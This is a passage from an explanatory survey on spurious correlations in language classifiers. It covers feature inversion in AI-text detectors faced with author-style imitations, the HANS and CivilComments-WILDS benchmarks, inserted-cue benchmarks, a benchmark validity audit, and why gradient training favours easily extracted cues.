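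DeBERTa could not represent the formatting cue, but this did not improve its results elsewhere. Averaged over transfers between all ten collections, it scored 0.649 and RoBERTa scored 0.662. Transfers between arXiv collections that share the cue raise RoBERTa's average, so this comparison understates RoBERTa's weakness on clean text. Even so, DeBERTa must have had trouble with other differences between the collections.

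### When a model imitates an author

Repairing the formatting removes line-break cues but leaves differences in writing style. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether those differences hold when a language model imitates a particular person. Its benchmark, StyloBench, has literary and blog parts.

For the literary part, they took passages by seven authors, including Jane Austen, Plato and Mark Twain, and fine-tuned three language models on each author's books. Each model then continued passages from their first 30 tokens. For the blog part, they gave four larger models one to three posts by a blogger and asked them to continue another post in the same style. For the ordinary case, they used English texts from M4, which cover Wikipedia, Reddit, how-to articles, peer reviews and paper abstracts.

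The main experiments use seven detectors that nobody trained on labelled examples. These compute a score from the probabilities that an existing language model, GPT-J, assigns to the words of a text. The log-likelihood detector averages the logarithms of those probabilities. Fast-DetectGPT compares the text with alternatives sampled from the model, Lastde also measures how much the probabilities vary along the text, and the entropy detector measures how uncertain the model is about each next word. AUROCs for these four detectors show how unstable the scores are:

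| Detector | ChatGPT, M4 | GPT-4o, blogs | Llama-3.1-8B, literary | Phi-4, literary | Qwen3-4B, literary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Lastde | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Entropy | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

An AUROC of 0.09 means that Fast-DetectGPT ranked the human passage as more machine-like than the imitation in 91% of pairs, so its score still separated the two classes, but in the wrong direction. The entropy detector also reversed, although its AUROC rose, because it had usually ranked ordinary ChatGPT texts as less machine-like than human ones. If a developer had noticed this on M4 and flipped the detector's sign, its AUROC would have fallen from 0.74 on M4 to 0.24 on the imitations.

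Gao and colleagues found AUROCs below 0.5 in 93 of 147 literary tests and in 25 of 140 tests on M4. The entropy detector accounts for 15 of those 25. Excluding it sharpens the contrast, with 90 of 126 literary tests (71%) below 0.5 and 10 of 120 on M4 (8%). The remaining M4 cases show that reversal does not require imitation. For example, on text from text-davinci-003, the log-likelihood detector had an AUROC of 0.99 for peer reviews and 0.22 for paper abstracts.

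The generator matters as well as the type of text. On the same human blog posts, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.99 against imitations by Qwen2.5-72B and 0.58 against those by GPT-4o. This makes it hard to attribute the literary reversals to imitation alone. The three literary generators were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and Gao and colleagues sampled from them at a setting that encourages varied output. Small base models sampled this way can drift off topic, which would make their text less predictable than a novelist's even if they had not been trained on that novelist's work. Running the same models at the same setting without the author-specific training would separate the two explanations.

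Text processing may also have contributed. The Mark Twain passage that Gao and colleagues print has lost most of its sentence-ending punctuation. In their blog example, all four machine continuations contain paragraph breaks, while the human post has none. Two examples cannot establish a pattern, but the arXiv case is a good reason to run a surface probe on StyloBench.

### Finding the direction that inverts

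To find what reverses, Gao and colleagues looked inside GPT-2, a small language model. They ran texts through it and recorded the list of numbers, or vector, that one of its last layers produced at the final token. Let g₊ and g₋ be the vectors for a machine text and a human text in the general domain, and s₊ and s₋ those for the imitation domain. The differences between machine and human are

v_G = g₊ − g₋ and v_S = s₊ − s₋

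Now take a direction w, a vector of length 1. The dot product w·v_G is positive if the machine text lies further along w than the human text does, and negative if it lies less far. If the order differs between the two domains, w·v_G and w·v_S have opposite signs and their product is negative. The direction that inverts most strongly is the one that makes the sum of these products, over many sets of four texts, as low as possible:

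Σ (w·v_G)(w·v_S) = wᵀAw, with A = Σ ½(v_G v_Sᵀ + v_S v_Gᵀ)

Averaging the two outer products makes the matrix A symmetric without changing the sum. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, u₂ and so on, and multiplying uₖ by A only rescales it by a factor λₖ, its eigenvalue. Any direction can be written as w = Σ cₖuₖ, where the squares of the cₖ add up to 1. Substituting this gives

wᵀAw = Σ λₖcₖ²

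This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot fall below the smallest one. It reaches that minimum when w is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

For example, suppose v_G = (2, 1) and v_S = (2, −1). Machine text scores higher than human text on the first coordinate in both domains, but the order flips on the second. The matrix A is then diagonal, with entries 4 and −1. Its smallest eigenvalue is −1, and the corresponding eigenvector is (0, 1), which points along the coordinate that flips.

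A search of this kind will find some inverted direction in almost any pair of domains, so finding one is not in itself evidence of a trap. For a single set of four texts, the smallest eigenvalue is ½(v_G·v_S − |v_G||v_S|), which is negative unless the two differences point in exactly the same direction. Evidence of a trap has to come from what the direction explains in other data.

Gao and colleagues ran two such checks. First, they measured how far apart machine and human texts lay along the direction in 45 subsets of M4 and StyloBench, and compared this with each detector's AUROC. The rank correlations were between −0.77 and −0.87 for six detectors and 0.58 for the entropy detector. Because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, only the size of the correlations and the entropy detector's opposite sign are informative.

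Second, they shuffled the tokens of texts to destroy their meaning and sorted the shuffled texts by position along the inverted direction. They labelled one end positive and the other negative, then tested how well the detectors separated them. The six detectors scored above 0.6 on average, and the entropy detector scored below 0.4. When they sorted the shuffled texts along a perpendicular direction instead, average scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. This check is stronger than the first because the test sets differ almost only in the property being tested.

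### Predicting the shift with StyloCheck

StyloCheck uses the second check to predict how a detector's accuracy will change on imitations. It starts with one general and one literary human text, creates 800 shuffled versions of each, and keeps the 50 that lie furthest along the inverted direction and the 50 that lie least far. The detector then has to separate the two sets. An AUROC well above 0.5 predicts a loss of accuracy, one below 0.5 predicts a gain, and one near 0.5 predicts little change.

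To test the forecasts, Gao and colleagues built 100 such probe sets and repeatedly averaged the detectors' scores over five of them. In each run, they correlated these averages with the detectors' actual losses between M4 and the literary texts. In the detailed results, the correlation exceeded 0.5 in 90% of runs and 0.7 in 78%. The abstract and introduction make stronger claims, including that the correlation consistently stays above 0.85.

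Each correlation is based on only seven detectors, and one outlier, the entropy detector, could produce much of it. StyloCheck also needs labelled human and machine texts from the new domain to find the inverted direction. It could save the work of testing many detectors on a known kind of imitation, but it cannot predict a reversal in a domain from which nobody has examples.

### Do trained detectors reverse too?

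The seven detectors behind these results depend on predictability and variation because their designers chose those scores, not because the detectors learned to use them through standard training. An appendix to the paper by Gao and colleagues covers two detectors that did learn from labelled texts.

After training on M4, RoBERTa scored an AUROC of 0.999 there. It averaged 0.533 on the literary imitations, compared with 0.524 for a version without this training, and 0.648 on the blog imitations. Its performance therefore usually fell towards chance, and no score was as low as Fast-DetectGPT's 0.09. Its literary scores varied, from 0.35 on Llama's imitations of Austen to 0.69 on Llama's imitations of Dostoyevsky. For DeTeCtive, the other trained detector, the summary gives a literary average of 0.54 but the detailed results average about 0.69, so it is hard to draw any conclusion from it.

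Training RoBERTa on the literary texts raised its score on them to almost 1, but it scored only 0.71 on M4 and 0.68 on the blogs. A trained detector can evidently learn cues that work within each domain. Gao and colleagues have not demonstrated a trained detector that reverses across a whole domain.

### Does low diversity still mean machine?

Gao and colleagues link the reversal to diversity, arguing that ordinary machine text is less varied than human text, while imitations can be more varied and less coherent. To test this, they used RoBERTa to turn each token into a point in a high-dimensional space, then estimated how many dimensions each text's points fill. They assumed that more varied wording fills more dimensions, and did not count distinct words.

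In general news text, this estimate was 10.0 for human writing and 6.6 for machine writing. The order reversed in the literary domain, where the estimates were 12.0 and 13.1. It also reversed for a similar measure on whole sentences.

The literary figures cover only one author, Austen, and one generator, Phi-4, and Austen is unusual. Lastde, the detector in the table that most directly measures variation, scored between 0.15 and 0.26 on imitations of Austen, but at least 0.60 on the other six authors with every generator. If imitations were generally more varied than the original writing, Lastde should have reversed for those authors too.

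Most other studies find lower lexical diversity in machine text than in human text. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) reviewed 44 studies, and nearly all of those that measured lexical diversity agreed. Two reported higher diversity in machine text, although one of them found less variety in function words. This agreement covers a narrow range of models, languages and prompts. Of the 44 studies, 25 used GPT-3.5, 40 looked at English and only 9 tried more than one prompt.

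El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, give the best evidence that the vocabulary cue is stable. They trained linear classifiers on 284 linguistic features, using texts from 30 language models in 10 domains. Three of the features measure lexical richness: the type-token ratio, the number of words found nowhere else in the collection, and the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

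Removing the three richness features lowered macro-F1 from 0.832 to 0.689 on familiar domains and models, and from 0.811 to 0.575 on four new domains with texts from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol. A classifier with only those three features scored 0.894 on the new domains, better than the classifier with all 284. When El Attar and colleagues held out each of the original ten domains in turn, removing the richness features reduced performance every time, by between 2.0 and 27.8 percentage points.

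Although these tests measure the features' usefulness rather than their direction, a linear classifier gives each feature a fixed weight, so removing the richness features should have helped if they had reversed in a held-out domain. The consistent losses suggest that the three features together mostly kept their direction. The tests do not isolate vocabulary diversity, because the type-token ratio can partly act as a proxy for length and the count of unique words depends on which other texts are in the collection.

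Pudasaini and colleagues found that the features that best separated human and machine text within one benchmark were also the most sensitive to changes in domain, formatting and length. The features that most influenced the classifiers' decisions differed markedly between their two benchmarks, one of which has longer, more narrative texts.

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, tested whether linguistic features could explain such failures. Their detectors were nearly perfect on familiar data, but those trained on paper abstracts fell to as little as 57% accuracy on news. For each of 80 features, they took the gap between human and machine text in the training data, subtracted the gap in the test data, and correlated the result with accuracy. When the domain changed, no feature's correlation remained significant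 after correction for the number of tests. The moving-average type-token ratio, a measure of vocabulary diversity, was among the leading features only when the generating model changed and the domain stayed the same.

This does not rule out lexical diversity as a cause, because the method would miss many reversals. Every pair of domains enters the calculation twice, once in each direction, and the shift has the opposite sign the second time. Suppose machine text is less diverse in news and more diverse in reviews, and detectors fail equally badly in both directions. One failure is then paired with a positive shift and the other with an equal negative shift, so they cancel and the correlation is zero. The method detects only differences between the two directions of transfer. Correlating accuracy with the size of the shift, regardless of sign, would be a better test.

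The studies that find a stable cue varied different things from the one that finds a reversal. El Attar and colleagues varied the subject matter and the model, but had every model continue a human text from its first 30 words, with no instruction about style. Gao and colleagues instead trained or prompted models to write like a particular person. Low diversity may well remain a sign of ordinary machine output in many domains but fail when someone tries to change the style.

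### Is a real difference in style spurious if it reverses?

Voznyuk and Grabovoy call formatting cues spurious by construction. They treat differences in style as legitimate signals but concede that even those can reverse. Gao and colleagues distinguish feature inversion from spurious correlation because in inversion the link reverses rather than weakens. Other researchers also use "spurious correlation" for links that reverse. In the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, a standard example of a spurious correlation, the link between colour and label reverses almost completely.

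The definitions from the previous section are hard to apply to machine-text detection because "machine-written" describes where a text came from, whereas "positive" describes what a review expresses. Replacing half the words in a generated essay with rarer ones would change its vocabulary diversity but not its origin. Defining a cue as spurious whenever changing it leaves the label unchanged is therefore of little use to anyone building a detector, because it would make every stylistic sign of machine authorship spurious, including those that work in all known domains.

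For this task, it is more useful to ask whether the difference would remain if the dataset builders had collected both kinds of text in the same way. The difference in line breaks would disappear, because the breaks came from the source files of the human abstracts. Lower vocabulary diversity could remain, because it results from how a model chooses words. It is therefore evidence of authorship, although it can be imitated.

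On this view, lexical diversity is more like the word "unpredictable" in product reviews than the name "Spielberg" in film reviews. It is informative, but which class it indicates depends on the generator, its sampling settings and its instructions. Line breaks are closer to a spurious cue, but developers have the same reason to test both on new data, because a misclassification does as much harm when it is caused by a human author's style as when it is caused by a file format.

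## What do benchmarks of spurious correlation in language tasks show, and can they be trusted?

A benchmark is a shared dataset with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. To measure reliance on a spurious cue, some benchmark builders write test examples in which a known cue points to the wrong label. Others group natural text by label and cue, or insert a cue into it. All of them must choose the cue in advance, but researchers found the formatting cues in machine-text detection only after the datasets were in use.

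### HANS: sentence pairs in which word overlap misleads

In natural language inference (NLI), a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise usually follows from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI would learn to treat this tendency as a rule. They built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which the rule fails half the time.

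HANS covers three versions of the rule. The lexical overlap heuristic counts any hypothesis made up of words from the premise as entailed. The subsequence heuristic also requires the words to form an unbroken run in the premise, and the constituent heuristic requires them to form a complete grammatical unit there, such as a clause.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
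| Lexical overlap | The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes |
| Lexical overlap | The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | No |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Tourists helped the lawyer. | Yes |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | No |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | The actor slept. | Yes |
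| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | No |

Training on MultiNLI rewards a model for learning these rules because they usually give the right label. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time, and the other two are right about 95% of the time. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with another crude rule, that a missing negation means contradiction, and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

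For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences together, and used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions. Overlap is complete in every example, so it carries no information about the label. A model that follows the overlap rule always answers "entailment", so it scores 100% on the half where the rule works, 0% on the other half, and 50% overall.

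The four models tested came close to this pattern. Averaged over the fifteen misleading templates, accuracy was between 1% and 6% for three earlier neural models and 12% for BERT. BERT got about half the examples with "if" or "unless" clauses right, but none of those in which the subject and object are swapped.

Low scores on HANS could also mean that the sentences are hard. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on it, even after McCoy and colleagues had excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions. Other researchers had measured 92% for crowdworkers on MultiNLI. However, the crowdworkers on HANS scored about the same on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), while almost all the models' errors were on non-entailment. This imbalance in the models' errors is better evidence that they rely on a heuristic than their low scores are.

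A high score is harder to interpret because a model can learn the templates. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most models did very well on HANS. When they left some templates out of the added data and tested BERT on those, it did well on several but scored 0% on passive premises that entail the hypothesis. The added data still contained passive premises that don't entail the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned another spurious cue, treating a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. Even so, training on the full set of added examples improved BERT's results on a separate dataset of comparative sentences, so it had learned more than the templates.

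### CivilComments-WILDS: natural comments divided into groups

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of benchmarks for testing models on data that differs from their training data. Its toxicity benchmark, CivilComments-WILDS, contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. The sixteen groups mentioned earlier come from this benchmark, and each pairs a label (toxic or not) with one of eight demographic identities. A classifier may wrongly treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity.

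The groups overlap, so a comment about Black women counts under both identities. A comment that mentions none of the eight identities belongs to no group but still counts towards average accuracy. The identities describe the people mentioned, not the commenter.

The split by label matters because toxic comments are the minority. If 90% of the comments that mention some identity are harmless, a classifier that never flags any of them would score 90% on that identity overall, but 0% on its toxic group. Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest accuracy the classifier can have on a new site with a different mix of the same sixteen groups, as long as the comments within each group are of the same kind.

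Standard training leaves a wide gap between average and worst-group accuracy. Among the methods compared in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), standard training had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT averaged 92.6% but reached only 59.0% on its worst group. Researchers still use the benchmark with the same sixteen groups, as in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

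Worst-group accuracy does not show which kind of error a classifier makes. A classifier that treats an identity as a sign of toxicity will wrongly flag harmless comments about that identity, but it will also catch more of the toxic ones. Low accuracy on a group of toxic comments therefore points to some other weakness, such as a general tendency to underpredict the rarer label.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the same corrective training method twice, once with cues found by their own discovery procedure and once with a list of insults. The discovered cues gave higher accuracy on all eight non-toxic groups and lower accuracy on all eight toxic ones. They attribute this pattern to stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with the discovered cues and 69.3% with the insults. If their explanation is right, a classifier can rely less on the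 identity cue and still score worse on the benchmark meant to measure that reliance.

### The better model on one benchmark is the worse on the other

Ravuru and Srivastava also report recent results for BERT and RoBERTa on both benchmarks. They used standard training and averaged three runs.

| Benchmark and measure | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, accuracy | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| CivilComments-WILDS, worst-group accuracy | 59.0% | 55.7% |

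On HANS, BERT is barely better than a model that always answers "entailment". If BERT and RoBERTa got every example right where the heuristic works, BERT would be right on about 5% of the misleading examples and RoBERTa on about 49%. On CivilComments, RoBERTa is 3.3 points worse than BERT. This difference is much smaller than the one on HANS, but it is larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.3 points for BERT and 0.7 for RoBERTa.

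Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pretraining overcomes the overlap heuristic but does not separate demographic identity from toxicity. This is plausible, because a model that has read more text may be better at working out who did what to whom, which is enough to solve many HANS examples. Grammar helps less in deciding whether a remark about a religious group is hostile. Two models are too few to confirm this explanation, but they do show that a good HANS score does not guarantee less reliance on other cues.

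### Inserted cues, from "honestly" to Hemingway

Researchers who insert a cue can control how strongly it correlates with the label and can reverse that correlation. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* that most earlier inserted cues, such as a fixed word or punctuation mark at the end of a text, were too simple. They built seven types of cue in three classes.

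Occurrence cues depend on what appears in the text. The three cues of this kind are the word "honestly", any of fifteen phrases with a similar meaning, and an opening sentence that says which country or city the reviewer wrote in. For style cues, the language model Llama 2 70B rewrote texts in formal or casual language, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway. The benchmark adds both kinds of cue to Yelp reviews, which have ratings of one to five stars, and to short texts labelled with one of four emotional states.

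Concept cues concern the subjects a text discusses. The task is to predict a beer's palate rating from a text that also includes a review of its aroma or appearance. In one version, texts with good palate ratings tend to discuss aroma, and texts with bad ones tend to discuss appearance. In the other, the aroma review has the same rating as the palate review.

Zhou and colleagues tied the word "honestly" to the Yelp ratings by adding it to no one-star reviews, 25% of two-star reviews, 50% of three-star reviews, 75% of four-star reviews and all five-star reviews. The ordinary test set had the same proportions, and the reversed test set had them in the opposite order. With equal numbers of each rating, a rule that predicts five stars when "honestly" appears and one star otherwise would score 40% on the ordinary test set and 0% on the reversed one.

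BERT did worse on the reversed test set for every cue. With "honestly" as the cue in the emotion data, its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%, below the 25% expected from picking one of the four labels at random. For the country and city cue, none of the place names in the test data had appeared in training. BERT's accuracy on Yelp still fell from 65.0% to 38.1%, so it must have learned something about the two categories rather than just memorising names.

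Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned three Llama models, all far larger than BERT, on the same data. The table averages their results over the six tests of occurrence cues, four of style cues and two of concept cues.

| Model | Loss in macro-F1 (points), occurrence cues | Style cues | Concept cues | All twelve tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35 | 37 | 17 | 33 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9 | 19 | 2 | 11 |
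| Llama 2 13B | 15 | 23 | 5 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9 | 25 | 12 | 15 |

The Llama models' scores fell less than BERT's on average, partly because they started lower. Llama 2 7B averaged 0.65 on the ordinary test sets, while BERT averaged 0.73. But Llama 2 7B also scored higher than BERT on the reversed sets, with 0.54 against 0.40.

Llama 2 13B lost more on average than Llama 2 7B, but almost all of the gap comes from one test. With "honestly" as the cue in the Yelp reviews, the 13B model fell from 0.72 to 0.16, while the 7B model fell from 0.51 to 0.47. Without that test, their average losses are 13 and 12 points. These results therefore give no reason to expect a model with 13 billion parameters to rely on cues more or less than one with 7 billion.

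Style cues caused the largest average losses in all four models, but it is unclear what the models learned from them. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the Shakespearean version of a beer review begins with "Hark!" and contains "dost" and "thine". A classifier could recognize such texts by a few archaic words without representing an author's style. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may also have changed the meaning of some lukewarm reviews. Such changes would lower scores on both test sets, so they are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

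### Do inserted cues resemble natural ones?

In *Truth over Tricks*, a benchmark for misinformation detection, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on sixteen datasets, including rumours, fake news and false factual claims. They reversed cues already in the texts and, separately, cues they had a language model insert, so the two kinds can be compared directly.

The natural cues were sentiment, writing style, topic and perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Wan and colleagues labelled the texts for each property. Then, without altering any text, they selected training and test sets that paired the property with opposite labels. For example, false items might be mostly negative in training and mostly positive at test. As a control, they trained the same detector on a random sample of the same size.

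Reversing a natural cue lowered the accuracy of a DeBERTa-based detector in 47 of 63 comparisons, raised it in 7 and left it unchanged in 9. The size of the effect varied widely. When sentiment reversed, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 31.0% on Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, but only from 96.1% to 90.2% on AntiVax, a set of tweets about vaccines. Some test sets seem to have been tiny. In one case accuracy rose from 71.4% to 92.9%, which matches 10 and then 13 correct answers out of 14. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any single dataset's result.

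For the inserted cues, Llama 3 8B rewrote the texts with a given sentiment, tone or choice of words. These cues did much more damage:

| Cue reversed at test | DeBERTa's average accuracy without the reversal | With the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sentiment (15 datasets with usable figures) | 81% | 57% |
| Inserted sentiment (16 datasets) | 80% | 19% |
| Inserted tone, formal or informal | 80% | 7% |
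| Inserted word choice, simple or complex | 80% | 6% |

The inserted sentiment cue lowered the detector's score by 61 points and the natural one by 24, even though the detector and almost all the datasets were the same. This is probably because the language model made the sentiment of each text obvious, while sentiment in natural texts is often mixed or mild. An experiment with inserted sentiment would therefore exaggerate how much sentiment harms detection in ordinary news.

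Some natural cues are stronger, however. For example, double spaces in some collections of human-written abstracts predicted the label almost every time. Inserted cues are more like these accidents of file processing than like ordinary differences in tone.

Rewriting can also add unintended cues. In one condition, Wan and colleagues used prompts that asked only for a paraphrase or general rewrite, without specifying a style. Reversing the pairing between prompts and labels still lowered the trained detectors' average accuracy from 77–80% to 11–23%. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise traces of the prompts. When a language model inserts a cue, other changes it makes at the same time may therefore cause part of the measured loss of accuracy.

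Attempts to insert a cue can also fail. Wan and colleagues asked the model to write like a young or elderly person, or like a man or a woman, and reversing these cues lowered DeBERTa's score by only about 6 points. But when experts tried to identify the intended age or gender, they performed close to chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.035, where 1 is perfect agreement). For sentiment, tone and word choice, the kappa was 0.902. The small drop therefore doesn't show that detectors ignore an author's age or gender, because the cue was barely present.

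The two large language models in the comparison, Mistral and Llama 3, lost at most about 6 points under any inserted cue. Wan and colleagues call them robust, but they only prompted these models and did not train them on the altered data, so the models could not learn the cue's link with the label. The models' accuracy on the original texts was also only 54% and 59%.

### An audit of the benchmarks

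Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, asked whether benchmarks agree on which training methods best reduce reliance on spurious cues. In published results for two image benchmarks, Waterbirds and NICO++, the best method on the first was the second worst on the second. They proposed three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no problem for a better method to solve.
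- Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies, so that the benchmark can separate good methods from bad ones.
- The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones. They call this convergent validity.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measured how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious cue. They trained one model in the standard way and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, which makes the cue less useful. They then compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct labels in the worst group:

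K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | standard model) ]

A large positive K means the worst group becomes much easier when training discourages use of the cue. If K is near zero, the group is probably hard for other reasons. When Bell and colleagues altered image datasets, K rose as they strengthened the correlation between cue and label and fell when they added noise that obscured the cue.

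Only two of the eleven benchmarks examined, CivilComments and a version of MultiNLI, use text. Researchers usually divide the MultiNLI examples into groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation.

| Measure | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy across groups, standard training | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods | 8.1 | 10.9 |
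| K | 1.00 | −0.15 |
| Convergent validity (higher is better) | 0.30 | −0.04 |

CivilComments met all three criteria. MultiNLI met only the first two, and its negative K suggests that its worst group is hard for some reason other than negation. Bell and colleagues stress that they are criticising the reuse of MultiNLI as a benchmark for spurious correlations, not the dataset itself, which its creators built to test inference.

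The evidence on convergent validity is weaker for text than for images. Bell and colleagues used BERT for the text benchmarks and ResNet-50, an image model, for the others, and they note that K values from different models are not comparable. Because the audit includes only two text benchmarks, their convergent validity scores have to depend largely on comparisons between the two models. CivilComments clearly meets the first two criteria, but it is uncertain whether it agrees with similar text benchmarks. The audit does not cover HANS or the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues.

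Eight different methods came first across the eleven benchmarks, but this somewhat overstates how much the results differ, because some leads were negligible. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, came first on both MultiNLI and CivilComments. Its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 72.53%, and another method's was 72.50%. However, results did differ between the two text benchmarks with the clearest cues. Ravuru and Srivastava found that the best method for BERT on HANS was one of the weaker ones on CivilComments.

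Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In five of eight cases, this worked better than choosing the method with the best average across all benchmarks. They left CivilComments out of that test because no suitable benchmark was available for comparison, so the advice is untested for text.

### Cues missing from the list

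Dividing a test set into groups exposes hidden failures only if someone has thought of the right groups. To see what the CivilComments list leaves out, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose cues without showing it the labels or the list of identities. They kept ten that predicted toxicity in two separate parts of the training data. Six contained identity terms and together covered all eight identities except "male" and "female". Another was related to identity but used none of the listed terms. The other three were derogatory language, interjections and frequent use of "you" and other second-person pronouns.

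Derogatory language is part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier that relies on it is not necessarily making a mistake. Interjections and second-person pronouns are better candidates for spurious cues. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited comments to remove the cues, the predicted probability of toxicity fell for all ten in both BERT and RoBERTa, though they often removed several cues at once.

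A test on the sixteen groups could easily miss a classifier's reliance on a word like "you". Suppose the classifier wrongly flags many harmless comments that address the reader, and such comments are equally common for every identity. Accuracy would fall by a similar amount in all eight non-toxic groups. The worst-group score might fall a little, or not at all if the worst group is a toxic one, and the results wouldn't show that pronouns were the cause. HANS has the same limitation, since a model could pass it and still treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

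Adding cues to the list helps only until the groups become too small. Ten yes-or-no cues and two labels give 2¹⁰ × 2 = 2,048 possible combinations. CivilComments-WILDS has about 269,000 training comments, an average of 131 per combination, and many combinations would be empty or nearly so. The benchmark avoids this problem by grouping comments by one identity at a time, which keeps the groups large. But a failure confined to comments with two particular cues, such as a religious identity and a direct address to the reader, can then be hidden in a larger group's average.

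## Why do classifiers take the cue, and do larger language models still do so?

In the worked example at the start, the classifier followed text length because length predicted the label better than the opinion in the words did. But classifiers can follow a cue even when it predicts the label less well than the intended signal. Which feature a model follows also depends on how easily it can extract each one from the text and how many training examples contradict the cue.

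### How an inferior cue gets ahead

To measure how easy a feature is to extract, researchers use a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) summarises earlier work in which pretrained models tended to generalise from the feature that was more "extractable" by this measure. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same preference in models trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs instead of supplying the right answers. However, the spurious feature was easier to extract in only five of that paper's ten sentiment and toxicity set-ups, and the intended feature was easier in the rest.

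Ease of extraction matters because training proceeds in small steps. For a classifier that adds up weighted features, each step of standard training changes the weight of feature j in proportion to

(1/n) × Σ (1 − pᵢ) yᵢ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of the feature in text i, yᵢ is the label (+1 or −1), and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the correct label. Examples that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence have little influence, because 1 − pᵢ is close to zero.

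Suppose the intended signal takes the values +1 and −1 and always agrees with the label. The cue agrees only 90% of the time, but its values in the model's activations are twice as large, at +2 and −2. All weights start at zero, so pᵢ is 0.5 for every example. The average of yᵢxᵢⱼ is 1 for the signal and 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 for the cue, so the cue's weight grows faster. Because this larger weight is multiplied by values twice as large, the cue initially contributes 3.2 times as much to the prediction as the signal does. Early in training, the classifier therefore follows the cue and predicts the wrong label whenever the two conflict.

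Whether the cue's weight keeps rising depends on how many training examples contradict it. Suppose the cue now contributes 2 to the log-odds and the signal 0.6. When they agree, the sum is 2.6 and the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 6.9%. When they conflict, it gives the wrong label 80%. If 10% of examples contradict the cue, their combined influence (0.1 × 0.80 = 0.080) exceeds that of the rest (0.9 × 0.069 = 0.062), and the cue's weight begins to fall. If only 1% contradict it, their influence is 0.008 against 0.068 for the rest, and the weight keeps rising.

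With enough further training, the classifier would rely more on the signal than on the cue in both cases, because the signal is never wrong. But if no example contradicts the cue, both weights grow in a fixed proportion, and the cue contributes four times as much as the signal however long training lasts.

### What 727 exceptions can do

Real training sets may contain very few examples that contradict the cue. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for them in two datasets of nearly 400,000 sentence pairs each. In MultiNLI, they found 727 hypotheses that use only words from the premise but do not follow from it, about 0.2% of the training data. McCoy and colleagues, who counted differently, found 261. In Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same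 thing, only 247 pairs contain exactly the same words but differ in meaning.

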